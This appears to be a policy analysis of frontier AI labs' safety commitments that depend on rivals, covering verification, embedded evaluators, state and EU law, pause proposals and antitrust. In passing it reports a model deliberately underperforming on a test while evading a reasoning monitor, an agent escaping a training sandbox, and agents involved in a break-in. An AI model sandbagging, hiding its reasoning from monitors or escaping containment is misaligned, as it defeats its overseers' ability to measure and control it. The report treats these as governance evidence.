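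EU members then debated a move to 30% between 2009 and 2011 without reaching agreement. Skovgaard (2013), in *The Limits of Entrapment*, argues that governments skeptical of a high target had found it hard to object in 2007 because they had already endorsed the principles behind it. By 2009 the economic crisis and changes in the international negotiations had made objections easier. An AI company's leaders could similarly promise extra restraint while that costs nothing, then disagree about whether to deliver it when money is short.

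Part of the difficulty was that the EU could offer other countries only a modest reward. *Can conditional commitments break the climate change negotiations deadlock?* (2012) estimates that when one major emitter cuts emissions, it lowers the cost of cutting them for the others. But the savings seemed too small to make the others change their policies much on their own. The terms were also vague, since countries could disagree about which cuts were "comparable". Before the Paris talks in 2015, the EU explicitly rejected using a conditional target again as a negotiating tool, according to Evans (2015), in *How ambitious is the EU’s offer to the Paris climate change talks?*

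*Conditionality and the Politics of Climate Change* (Aklin, Buntaine and Mildenberger, 2023) reports survey experiments on how the public reacts to conditional climate pledges, with over 10,000 people in ten countries. In one experiment, participants learned of another country's hypothetical pledge and said how far their own country should cut emissions. A conditional pledge made no difference to their answers. An unconditional pledge slightly increased the cut they supported, but only if it was larger than the cut they already favored. One explanation is that people see a conditional pledge as a sign of weak commitment.

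The surveys measured voters' opinions, and AI executives surely watch their competitors more closely than most voters watch foreign climate policy. In another of the experiments, which may be more useful to a company writing a clause, people generally wanted their own country to cut emissions unconditionally up to the level needed to prevent dangerous warming, and accepted conditions only on further cuts. Anthropic's policy is similar in that it includes plans the company will carry out alone and conditions on going further. However, the unconditional plans fall short of what the company says the whole industry should do.

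### Amodei's race to the top

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive describes a way of influencing rivals that doesn't depend on a conditional promise, which he calls the "Race to the Top" (Amodei, 2026). A company shows that a responsible practice is possible, and competitors adopt it because they want the same recruits, customers or press coverage. Amodei asks people who join Anthropic because of a particular practice to say so to the companies they turned down. Once a few recruits have done so, he writes, other companies become much more interested in the practice "almost without fail".

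In the two-lab game, this works by changing the scores. If recruits and customers give a lab an extra 1.5 points for restraint, restraint scores 4.5 against a restrained rival, compared with 4 for racing, and 1.5 against a racing rival, compared with 1. Each lab then does better by showing restraint whatever the other does, so neither needs to monitor or trust the other. But if the reward is less than 1 point, racing still scores higher, so the approach should work best for practices that put a lab at little disadvantage compared with the goodwill they earn.

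The spread of safety frameworks fits this pattern. Many of the companies that adopted one after 2023 modeled it on Anthropic's. But this isn't good evidence that recruits or customers caused the spread, because METR was promoting the idea to the whole industry and governments later began to require such policies. Weaker promises may have spread in the same way, since OpenAI added its clause on lower safeguards six months after Anthropic's footnote on the same subject.

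Amodei cites a more recent case. Anthropic committed to hosting embedded evaluators, outsiders with access similar to an employee's, and a White House accord has since advocated similar steps across the industry. The order of events suggests that Anthropic may have contributed to this, but there may be other causes. Amodei's evidence about recruits is his own account of what he has seen, and he has an obvious interest in concluding that Anthropic makes its competitors safer.

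Restraint that sets a developer back is the hardest kind to get rivals to copy. Amodei calls the forces behind the race to the top very strong, but Anthropic justified dropping its promise to pause by arguing that less careful developers would set the pace if it stopped alone. Both claims could be true if competitors copy a report or a testing method but not a long delay. Amodei admits to a different tension, which is that a company has more influence when it is in the lead but speeds up the whole field by staying there.

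Shaya Zarkesh, a former Anthropic researcher, argues in a letter to former colleagues that Anthropic can't easily set an example for labs it has alienated, as EconoTimes' *Former Anthropic Researcher Says AI Safety May Require Trust Among Rival Labs* reports. He thinks labs also need communication, trust and shared standards. His objection is more serious if rivals copy Anthropic out of goodwill than if they do it to attract recruits, since a company can dislike Anthropic and still want to hire the same people.

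Experiments give the idea some support. *Can Leading by Example Alone Improve Cooperation?* found that groups cooperated significantly more when one member led by contributing first. However, *Leader-Selection Mechanisms and Matching Protocols in Public Goods Games* describes evidence that the effect depends heavily on how the group gets its leader. The findings may not apply to Anthropic, because nobody chose it to lead and its rivals are trying to beat it.

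### What a careful rival gains

A clause gives a rival a reason to be careful only if the rival does better by being careful than by being careless. The table compares the two cases.

| Clause | If rivals are careful | If a rival is careless | What a rival gains by being careful |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, stop-and-assist | OpenAI stops competing with a project close to AGI and helps it | OpenAI keeps competing | It loses a competitor and gains that competitor's help |
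| OpenAI, section 4.3 | OpenAI keeps its safeguards | OpenAI may lower them | OpenAI doesn't loosen its own product in response |
| Anthropic, commitments on competitors | Anthropic delays if necessary to match them | Anthropic has no duty to match them by delaying | Possibly a delay at Anthropic, if every close competitor is careful |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | It presumably follows its own recommendations | It may not follow them | Unclear |

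The stop-and-assist clause offers by far the largest reward. A project that wanted OpenAI out of the race would have a strong reason to be careful if it believed the promise. But the reward comes only when a project is close to AGI, and a company deciding today how much to spend on safety can't count on being that project.

Section 4.3 applies only when a rival is careless, but it could still deter some rivals. A company that hoped to win customers with a less restricted model might hesitate if it expected OpenAI to loosen its restrictions too. The threat is weak because the clause allows OpenAI to respond, within limits, but doesn't require it to. OpenAI also doesn't promise extra restraint in return if a company that lacks safeguards adds them. If OpenAI has already lowered its safeguards, it has to keep them stronger than the rival's as the rival improves, but this only restores protection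 that OpenAI had before.

Unlike OpenAI's section 4.3, Anthropic's commitment offers a careful rival a possible delay while Anthropic catches up on safety. This duty depends on strong evidence about every close competitor, so it rewards openness as well as care, but no company can be sure of securing the delay by its own efforts. Anthropic separately promises to try to match a clearly better protection, even if only one rival has it. That rival gains no head start, but it can expect a competitor to take on a similar burden, which makes being careful less of a disadvantage.

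## Who decides that a condition is met, and what holds them to it

Before OpenAI can lower its safeguards under section 4.3, it must "rigorously confirm" that a rival is careless. Anthropic has to delay for competitors only if it has strong evidence that they are careful. Under both policies, someone must find out how another company protects its models, and someone must decide whether the evidence is good enough.

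### What outsiders can learn about a rival's safeguards

The fullest public source is usually a system card, a developer's report on a new model's abilities, test results and protections. A competitor reading OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) would learn that Astra has several layers of protection against misuse. OpenAI trains the model to refuse dangerous requests. A fast classifier picks out conversations about biology or hacking, and a slower model checks them and can block an answer. OpenAI can also restrict or ban accounts that keep making dangerous requests.

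A competitor would find it hard to compare the scores in the card with its own. For example, OpenAI designed one set of severe biological requests to get past its own models, and ran the test without the extra safeguards that protect the public version. Astra refused 98.2% of these requests, and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 10.3%. OpenAI warns that even the scores in its own earlier system cards are generally not comparable with the new ones, because its tests and grading methods change.

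OpenAI publishes only a summary of its internal Safeguards Report, leaving out details that could help attackers. Every careful developer has the same reason for secrecy, so a company with strong safeguards may struggle to prove that they are strong.

Competitors can also test a model once it is available. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, tested a version of Astra with its safeguards on. According to OpenAI, the model refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and still answered 95.3% of the harmless ones.

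The result can depend heavily on the tester's account. By default, Astra completed 2.4% of requests to build a proof-of-concept exploit, a working demonstration of a security flaw. For defenders with special access called Daybreak Blue, it completed 92%. OpenAI also makes the model more cautious for accounts it considers high-risk. A competitor could honestly conclude that Astra had nearly complete protection against such requests or almost none, depending on its account.

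Outside testers hired by OpenAI get more help than a competitor would. They can see which layer of protection blocked a request, which OpenAI says lets them look for weaknesses far more systematically than they could with ordinary access.

If one organization ran the same tests on every company's models, competitors could compare the results more easily. But the tests would measure only the models' behavior, not how well each company monitors its users or protects its weights.

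### Models that only employees use

Competitors know least about the models a company uses internally. The break-in at Hugging Face involved GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model that OpenAI has never named and has since deactivated. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI took a week to learn of the break-in. A competitor has little chance of discovering such an incident by itself if the developer needs a week to find out what its own models did.

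Apollo Research, which tests whether AI models covertly work against their developers, argues that outside testing usually comes too late. Evaluators have often examined only the finished model, shortly before its release. Its 2026 paper *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* gives three reasons why this isn't enough. A model can cause serious harm while only employees are using it, much of the risk depends on how the company monitors and controls its models, and a model may behave differently when it recognizes a test.

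OpenAI's experiments show how hard it can be to measure what a model can do. In one, OpenAI told Astra to do badly on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, and its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told Astra to avoid detection, a monitor that read only its written reasoning caught less than 11% of the deliberate errors, compared with nearly 100% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI concludes that it probably couldn't reliably catch a model that tried to underperform in secret.

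Because Astra was following instructions, the experiment shows that it can behave this way, but not that it usually does. Still, OpenAI's clause on lower safeguards depends on whether a rival's model has High or Critical capability, and Anthropic's commitments depend on whether a rival has a highly capable model. If a developer can't always be sure of its own test results, it should be cautious about claims about a rival's unreleased model.

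### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, the heads of several frontier developers promised to give embedded evaluators access to their internal systems, staff and documents. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends that the evaluations be continuous, with detailed public reports at least every quarter. Under its recommendations, the evaluations should at least cover how a company monitors its AI agents, what those agents are permitted to do, and whether its models are aligned.

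Anthropic made its pledge first, and Altman matched it on September 12. On November 16, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR and Apollo Research. Six Apollo staff will work inside OpenAI for four months, according to Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They will examine whether models try to undermine the controls on them or their successors, and whether OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind such attempts.

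Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access Altman had promised. Apollo Research's reference to "scoped rules of access" supports this criticism. However, OpenAI has agreed that Apollo Research may publicly explain the limits of its work, so readers should be able to tell what the evaluators couldn't examine.

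The pilot could give competitors their first independent evidence about OpenAI's unreleased models, but it wouldn't settle whether a clause applies. Apollo Research is studying whether models work against their developer, not whether OpenAI can stop criminals from misusing the models or spies from stealing them. A rival would need evidence on all three risks to judge whether OpenAI's safeguards were comparable to its own.

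METR may be in a better position to help, because it has reviewed one of Anthropic's Risk Reports and is now assessing OpenAI. An evaluator that knew both companies well could publish a comparison of their safeguards without revealing either company's secrets to the other. This might also raise fewer antitrust concerns than a direct exchange of information between the companies. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or disprove specific safety claims by developers. A claim that a company's safeguards meet a certain standard would fit that design well. But the paper also warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if the evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on the company's decisions.

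| Evidence | What a competitor can learn | What it still can't see |
|---|---|---|
| System cards | Test results and an outline of the protections | Details that could help attackers; scores it can compare with its own |
| Tests of released models | What the model refuses to do for a particular account | How the company watches its users and protects its weights |
| Open weights | Almost everything about that model's behavior | More capable models that the developer has kept to itself |
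| Embedded evaluators | How the company oversees its models internally | Anything outside the agreed scope |

### Who makes the decision

OpenAI's framework gives the final decision to "OpenAI Leadership", meaning the chief executive or a person the chief executive designates. The Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, but the leadership appoints the group's members and chair for one-year terms. The leadership can also act without the group, which OpenAI says cannot "filibuster". The board's Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision, but neither has to approve decisions in advance.

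Section 4.3 of OpenAI's framework says only "we" and doesn't specify who confirms the facts about a rival. If the usual procedure applies, the chief executive could approve weaker safeguards and the board committee might review them only afterward. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a risk assessment is good enough. If the report relies heavily on marginal risk, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve it, an extra step that OpenAI doesn't require.

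In each case, the company that judges its rival also has a financial stake in the answer. The clauses differ in which answer the company would prefer and in what happens when the evidence is unclear.

| Clause | Result if the condition is met | Evidence required | Result if the evidence is unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, stop-and-assist | OpenAI must stop competing | Not specified | OpenAI probably keeps competing |
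| OpenAI, section 4.3 | OpenAI may lower its safeguards | Rigorous confirmation | OpenAI keeps its safeguards |
| OpenAI, section 4.2 | Weaker safeguards may be sufficient | A review of rivals' models and public evidence about their safeguards | The advisory group uses its judgment |
| Anthropic, in the lead | Anthropic must delay if necessary | Clear evidence that nobody else is close | Anthropic has no duty to delay |
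| Anthropic, careful competitors | Anthropic must delay if necessary | Strong evidence about every close competitor | Anthropic has no duty to delay |

Section 4.3 handles this conflict of interest best, because it requires strong proof before OpenAI can conclude that a rival is careless, a finding that would benefit OpenAI. Anthropic's commitments require strong proof before the company has to act against its own interests, which favors the company. Anthropic could reverse this by promising to delay unless it had good evidence that a careless rival was close behind.

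A high standard of proof helps only if the company gathers evidence fairly. Suppose a rival's safeguards block 90% of dangerous requests, exactly as OpenAI's do. If OpenAI tested the rival's safeguards with 100 such requests, there is about a 4% chance that 16 or more would get through, making the rival look noticeably worse. If OpenAI ran ten independent tests of this kind, the chance of at least one result that bad would be about one in three. Employees under pressure to launch a product could then reach the convenient answer without faking anything, by paying more attention to that test than to the others.

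The company could avoid this by choosing its tests, and the result that would count as careless, before it examined the rival. It could also have an outside organization run the tests. OpenAI allows the advisory group to seek independent expert opinions but doesn't require it to.

### Whether anyone has used a clause

No developer appears to have invoked a clause that depends on what rivals do. OpenAI's silence is fairly strong evidence that it has not used section 4.3, because the company must publicly acknowledge any adjustment it makes under that section.

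It is much weaker evidence for section 4.2, under which the advisory group can take rivals' models into account without adjusting the requirements. OpenAI promises that its explanation of a major release will include any context about the model that was decisive. But a rival's release could influence a decision without being decisive, and readers might never learn about it.

OpenAI's recent releases show no sign of such influence. The company justified Astra's safeguards by the model's capabilities, without citing a rival's release. It kept the safeguards from the corresponding GPT-5.6 models when it introduced the less capable GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on September 22.

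Anthropic has published Risk Reports since February 2026 and doesn't appear to have defended a release on the grounds that rivals already posed the same danger. It has had little need to, because it considers the catastrophic risks from its models low, an assessment METR agreed with in its review of the July report. Its record therefore gives little indication of what it would do if it thought the risk was high.

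### Astra as a test

OpenAI's Astra model is the best recent example of how the company applies its framework when the stakes are high. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggests that the delay may be the first public case of a frontier lab slowing a model specifically because of hacking concerns.

OpenAI decided that Astra was a Critical model even though some of the evidence left room for doubt. In OpenAI's tests, Astra took 29 hours to build a working attack on a version of a web browser that lacked some of the usual protections, and 12 more hours to adapt the attack to the official release. Irregular, an outside security lab, found that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But OpenAI reports that Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, and that Astra solved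 none of the seven hardest challenges.

OpenAI could have used Irregular's results as a reason to avoid the stricter classification. It chose that classification anyway, and with it came delays and limits on who could use the model's most advanced hacking abilities. The label may also have helped advertise how powerful the model was, but on balance the decision counts against the view that OpenAI will always reach the most convenient conclusion.

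OpenAI had more freedom in deciding what the classification required. Its framework calls for a halt to further development of a Critical model until the company has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) explains that when the company could no longer rule out Critical capability on August 7, it paused only the internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet its new security controls. It restarted a large training run for future versions of Astra on August 28, four days before it confirmed that Astra was Critical.

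OpenAI can reasonably argue that it specified the necessary safeguards when it introduced the new controls, and that work continued only under them. On a stricter reading of the framework, it should have stopped all development until it had written a general standard for Critical models, which it still hasn't published. The framework doesn't clearly rule out either reading, so OpenAI was able to choose the one that let some work continue, without needing a clause about rivals.

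Outsiders also had little time to object before the model was in use. OpenAI released it and its system card together, two days after announcing that the safeguards were sufficient. On September 9, OpenAI revised the card to stress that a lack of observed failures in its alignment tests didn't prove that the model was reliable in other settings.

An important weakness of Astra as a test of section 4.3 is that there was no clear public evidence of a careless rival with a model at the same level. OpenAI was therefore under less pressure to use the clause than it might be in the future. It could perhaps have cited poorly protected open models at the High level, as the clause's wording arguably allows, and it is mildly reassuring that it didn't.

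### What California requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations must publish a safety framework and follow it. They must also publish a report when they release a new frontier model. The state attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation.

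SB 53 requires developers to explain their approach to catastrophic risk, but it leaves the level of protection largely up to them. If a company's legally required framework allowed it to lower its safeguards after a rival's release, the company could do so and still comply with SB 53, as long as it met the framework's conditions. If OpenAI put section 4.3 into such a framework, the attorney general could enforce its promise to stay more protective than the careless rival.

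OpenAI designates its Frontier Governance Framework, not its Preparedness Framework, as the document that meets its obligations under SB 53. The Frontier Governance Framework has no clause allowing weaker safeguards because of what a rival does. If OpenAI lowered its safeguards under section 4.3 of the Preparedness Framework and released a model with more risk than the Frontier Governance Framework allows, it would therefore violate SB 53. If the risk was within that limit, lowering the safeguards would probably be legal.

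Rivals' models could still influence that judgment. OpenAI's assessments under the Frontier Governance Framework may draw on market analyses and on "insights from other deployed models". Its lowest category of hacking risk includes models whose help is equivalent to "publicly available resources", but OpenAI doesn't specify whether those resources include open-weight models. The highest category is harder to weaken because OpenAI defines it by what a model can do to well-protected systems, without comparing the model to others.

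Under SB 53, a risk doesn't count as catastrophic if it comes from information that people can already get in a similar form from a source other than an AI foundation model. A careless rival therefore can't take a danger outside the law's definition by releasing a model. OpenAI similarly chose to compare some of its models' abilities with the tools available in 2021.

Anthropic treats its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary and has a separate document for legal compliance, the Frontier Compliance Framework. It has described the compliance framework in terms of risk levels and the protections that go with them, and appears to have kept its commitments about competitors in the voluntary policy. If Anthropic broke one of those commitments, it might not violate its duty to follow the compliance framework.

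The law still partly covers the voluntary policies. SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. A company that secretly lowered its safeguards while claiming to follow its published policy could be breaking the law, even if that policy wasn't its official framework. SB 53 also protects employees who report certain dangers and violations, and they are often the only people who could know that the company had misjudged a rival.

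### New York and the European Union

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, is due to take effect on January 1, 2027. Like California's SB 53, it requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California, and a new state office will oversee them. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. New York, like California, will mostly hold a company to its own framework, so a company could still follow a clause on rivals if its framework included one.

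The European Union's AI Act goes further by requiring developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce the systemic risks those models pose, even if their own policies would let them do less. A clause about rivals is therefore not a defense by itself. Even with such a clause, a company that has signed the Code of Practice would have to find a model's risks acceptable before going ahead.

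European penalties are also large enough to affect a major company's decisions. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine these developers up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million. A $1 million fine in California might seem minor compared with the savings from cheaper safeguards.

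Regulators can also see material that competitors can't. Developers that sign the Code give the EU's AI Office an unredacted copy of their safety framework, while OpenAI offers the public only a summary. Under SB 53, large developers must regularly send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models. So officials may learn about a dangerous unreleased model well before rival labs do. But neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's current clauses require the company to ask a regulator whether a condition about a rival has been met.

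## Shared rules in place of one lab's conditions

An agreement between labs binds competitors that would stay free to race if one lab only made its own commitments conditional on what they do. A law covers every developer in its territory, including those that would never have agreed, so no company there has to make its restraint depend on the others.

In the two-lab prisoner's dilemma, a lab gains a point by racing whatever the other does, even if both have promised restraint. If a law fines any lab that races the equivalent of 2 points, racing alone is worth 2 instead of 4, less than the 3 for joint restraint. Racing against a racing rival is worth −1 instead of 1, less than the 0 for holding back alone. Each lab then does better by holding back, whatever the other does. If regulators catch only half the violations, the fine has to be more than 2 points, because the average fine per violation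 must exceed the 1 point a lab gains by racing. A contract between the labs could also include penalties, if antitrust law allowed it.

### What rivals would have to do

Anthropic called for a pause in June 2026. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) describes the report behind the call, which warned that AI systems might design and train their own successors within two years (recursive self-improvement). According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic supported a pause only if several well-resourced labs "in multiple countries" agreed to stop on the same terms. This condition is easier to meet than the one in Anthropic's policy about matching careful competitors, because it doesn't require every close rival to take part. But labs in at least two countries would have to stop together, which no company can arrange by itself.

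In September, two leading figures in the industry argued for slowing down. *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, thought no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed. OpenAI reported the same day that its AI agents were putting in 3.1 workdays for every human workday.

About a week later, Amodei (2026) proposed a three-step plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Companies would first admit embedded evaluators, which Anthropic committed to do unilaterally. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and on limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone could verify compliance. Amodei wrote that AI's growing ability to build its successors had sped up progress drastically since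 the summer. The break-in at Hugging Face also alarmed him, and he feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm of AI agents could take over the entire internet.

On September 29, President Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (webindia123, 2026) reports that it has four layers of controls and audits, and that the signatories left open the possibility of later legislation. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) is more critical, summarizing the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." In these accounts, the companies agree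 to oversight, mostly their own, but do not agree to slow down. The Accord could still help with clauses that depend on what rivals do, because outside audits might provide some of the evidence about competitors that those clauses require.

Amodei and OpenAI both published new proposals on November 30. Amodei outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and rules on the overall pace of progress. Government agencies or testers they license would carry out the mandatory tests. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that Amodei would also block companies from training or deploying models above certain capability thresholds unless safety and security had improved to match.

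OpenAI proposed that the labs agree on limits to how capable AI becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people's own abilities grow, but a lab would have to show it had sufficient safeguards before passing each one. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI didn't propose a level for the first limit, an organization to check compliance or a penalty for breaking the rules.

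OpenAI suggested measuring progress by perplexity, as Pachocki had the week before. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If a model gives the next two words of a text probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8, their geometric mean is 1/4 and the perplexity is the inverse, 4. Better models give the right words higher probabilities, so their scores are lower. A shared trigger for slowing down needs a number that every lab can calculate, as perplexity is, but the labs would have to test their models on the same unseen text and adjust for differences in how the models divide it into units. Perplexity also misses some of what later training adds. For example, a lab could make a model much better at hacking without improving its predictions of ordinary text.

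| Proposal | What other developers would have to do | If one refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, June | Stop on the same terms, in several countries | Anthropic's condition fails if too few join |
| Pachocki, September | Stop scaling at maximum speed | No consequence |
| Amodei, September | Admit evaluators; agree on standards and limits to the pace | Governments could require the evaluators |
| White House Accord, September | Accept controls, audits and board oversight | No legal penalty |
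| Amodei, November | Obey a law on testing and pace | It would break the law |
| OpenAI, November | Show sufficient safeguards before passing each shared limit | Not specified |

Getting every lab to agree will be hard. When Anthropic called for a pause in June, one skeptic quoted by Scientific American said that even leaving China aside, "Elon Musk would never slow down". *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) reports that Musk and Altman both responded favorably to Amodei's September essay, but it is easy to approve of a plan that nobody has put into effect. The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* describes Altman taking his employees through three proposals that the industry has discussed, and predicts that OpenAI will find out how difficult a joint approach is.

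### Delays that did not wait for rivals

While these proposals were under discussion, Anthropic and OpenAI each held back unilaterally. In his November essay, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining (the first and longest stage of training) for its next frontier model from November to January. The delay will last at least six weeks, and Anthropic will extend it if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety by then. It is using the time to better protect its model weights and to improve alignment, meaning how well a model's behavior matches what people intend.

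Amodei attached no condition about competitors to the delay, and he said no particular security incident had prompted it. But competition probably influenced its length. Amodei called six weeks substantial because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Anthropic can lose six weeks and remain close to the front, but nobody knows whether it would have accepted a delay of a year.

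The delay sets Anthropic back, but only to a limited extent. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that Anthropic is moving more than 100 technical employees from capabilities work to safety and security, after moving dozens in earlier months. It is continuing smaller research projects, which Amodei expects to make up for "some (but far from all) of the delay". Customers keep access to all current models. Anthropic's shares, first listed only 11 days earlier, rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. One day's trading can have many causes, but investors evidently didn't see the delay as a serious setback.

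It is too early to tell whether rivals will fill the gap. The delay runs until at least January, and its effect on the market will appear only when the next generation of models comes out. Rojas notes that OpenAI and Google have kept up frequent updates, but they were doing so before Anthropic's announcement. If a rival started a training run earlier than planned or won customers because Anthropic was late, that would be evidence that rivals were filling the gap.

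To see what such a delay can achieve, suppose lab A would finish a powerful new model in week 30 and lab B would finish an equally powerful one in week 32.

| Who delays by six weeks | A finishes in week | B finishes in week | Delay before anyone has such a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 30 | 32 | None |
| A only | 36 | 32 | 2 weeks |
| A and B | 36 | 38 | 6 weeks |

When A waits alone, it delays the arrival of the first model of this kind by only two weeks. A's model still gets the full six weeks of safety work, which matters if the main danger is an accident with that model. The two labs don't have to pause at the same time. If B pauses later, but before it finishes, the last row is the same.

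Anthropic's other new commitment is not to use any model that advances the frontier for "research aimed at improving the capabilities of future AI models" during the 14 days after training it. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, quotes the full wording and is nearly speechless at how short the wait is. He had earlier compared AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and thought Amodei was proposing to slow to about 50 when the driver needed to stop. He now thinks slowing to 85 would have been a more accurate description of Amodei's proposal.

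The arithmetic supports Häggström. He supposes, optimistically in his view, that there will be six more generations of Claude between the takeoff of recursive self-improvement and extremely capable AI. Six 14-day waits would total 84 days, but they would delay progress by less than that because Anthropic's researchers could keep using the previous model. If each new model made research 20% faster than the last, each wait would set progress back by less than three days. The wait could still be useful if Anthropic spent it testing the new model before using it to help develop later ones, though two weeks is not long for that.

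This commitment doesn't depend on rivals either, but Amodei calls it an experiment, so Anthropic can easily end it. He recommends that a law require at least 60 days. The difference between 14 and 60 days roughly measures how much more restraint he thinks is reasonable when competitors have to show it too. Anthropic has also limited the internal use of one frontier model until it completes more tests, and it paused the general release of new frontier models until it had improved the classifiers that detect misuse.

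After its August pause over Astra, OpenAI paused again in September, when an AI agent escaped from a training sandbox, an environment meant to contain it. The company stopped training and testing its most capable models. Both pauses were responses to its own models, not to rivals. They are good evidence that a lab will sometimes stop alone, but a lab that has just lost control of an agent has reasons to stop that are unrelated to any general policy of restraint.

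OpenAI says the September pause came "at a real competitive cost", but the passage Constantin quotes gives no figure. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 that month, Claude Haiku 5.5 in October and two more models in November. Work on at least Opus 5.5 must have been well under way before OpenAI paused. The releases show that Anthropic kept going, but not that it sped up or did anything OpenAI had declined to do.

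The November posts also contain two broader promises. Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gives up humanity's control over its future. Amodei wrote that if Anthropic ever stopped believing AI could be built safely, "we would stop". Neither promise depends on what rivals do, so on paper both are stronger than the companies' clauses about competitors. But each company would decide for itself when its promise applied, and neither has described what evidence would persuade it.

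Amodei still thinks that stopping or pausing AI development is infeasible and undesirable, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". This is the perversity version of the replacement argument, in which stopping lets a worse actor take the lead. He uses it against a halt but accepts a slower pace, which is consistent as long as the slowdown is shorter than the lead over those states.

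### The antitrust problem

US antitrust law generally lets a company slow down by itself, but it prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrict competition. A promise of the form "we slow if you slow" is hard to classify as either. One company writes it, but if a rival responds by slowing down, the exchange can look like an offer and an acceptance. A court can infer an agreement from what the companies say and do, even without a signed contract.

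Even an offer that nobody accepts can be legally risky. In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) accused Valassis, a printer of newspaper coupon booklets, of inviting its only competitor to collude, and Valassis settled. Valassis executives had indicated on a public call with investors that the company would compete less hard on price if its rival did the same. An AI company that publicly offers to delay its models if others delay theirs would be making a similar kind of offer, though with a much better motive. Features such as clear terms and an evident link between rivals' conduct and the company's own help a conditional promise change rivals' behavior, but they also make it look more like a proposal for a deal.

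On September 18, 2026, about a week after Amodei's first essay, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI. The Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026) that the subscribers treat the company leaders' public support for slowing AI development as an illegal agreement. Their theory of harm is probably that if the labs slow down together, customers wait longer for better models and no lab has to fear losing them to a faster competitor.

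The companies have a good defense if the subscribers' only evidence is public statements. A company can approve of an idea without agreeing to carry it out, and the labs have announced their pauses at different times and for their own reasons. US law also broadly protects companies that jointly ask the government for new rules, even rules that would limit competition. But the subscribers could use a sentence from Amodei's essay, in which he wrote that a coordinated strategy would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". He sees this as removing an obstacle to caution, but an antitrust lawyer might read it as competitors agreeing not to compete.

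Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver covering talks about safety, while Altman said that safety work need not wait for one. They may both be right about different kinds of cooperation. Labs can publish research, give evaluators access and adopt the same tests without agreeing on when to release anything. An agreement not to train models beyond a certain level carries much more antitrust risk, and OpenAI's November proposal for shared limits comes close to such an agreement. The stop-and-assist clause in OpenAI's Charter would also carry antitrust risk, since OpenAI would be leaving a market while negotiating an agreement with the company that remained.

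The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) collects antitrust experts' views on AI companies agreeing to slow or coordinate new capabilities for safety. The business group quotes the experts anonymously and gives no exact counts. Most opposed a formal antitrust exemption but thought government guidance would help. Several suggested existing tools, such as a business review letter, in which the Justice Department says whether it currently intends to challenge a plan that companies have described.

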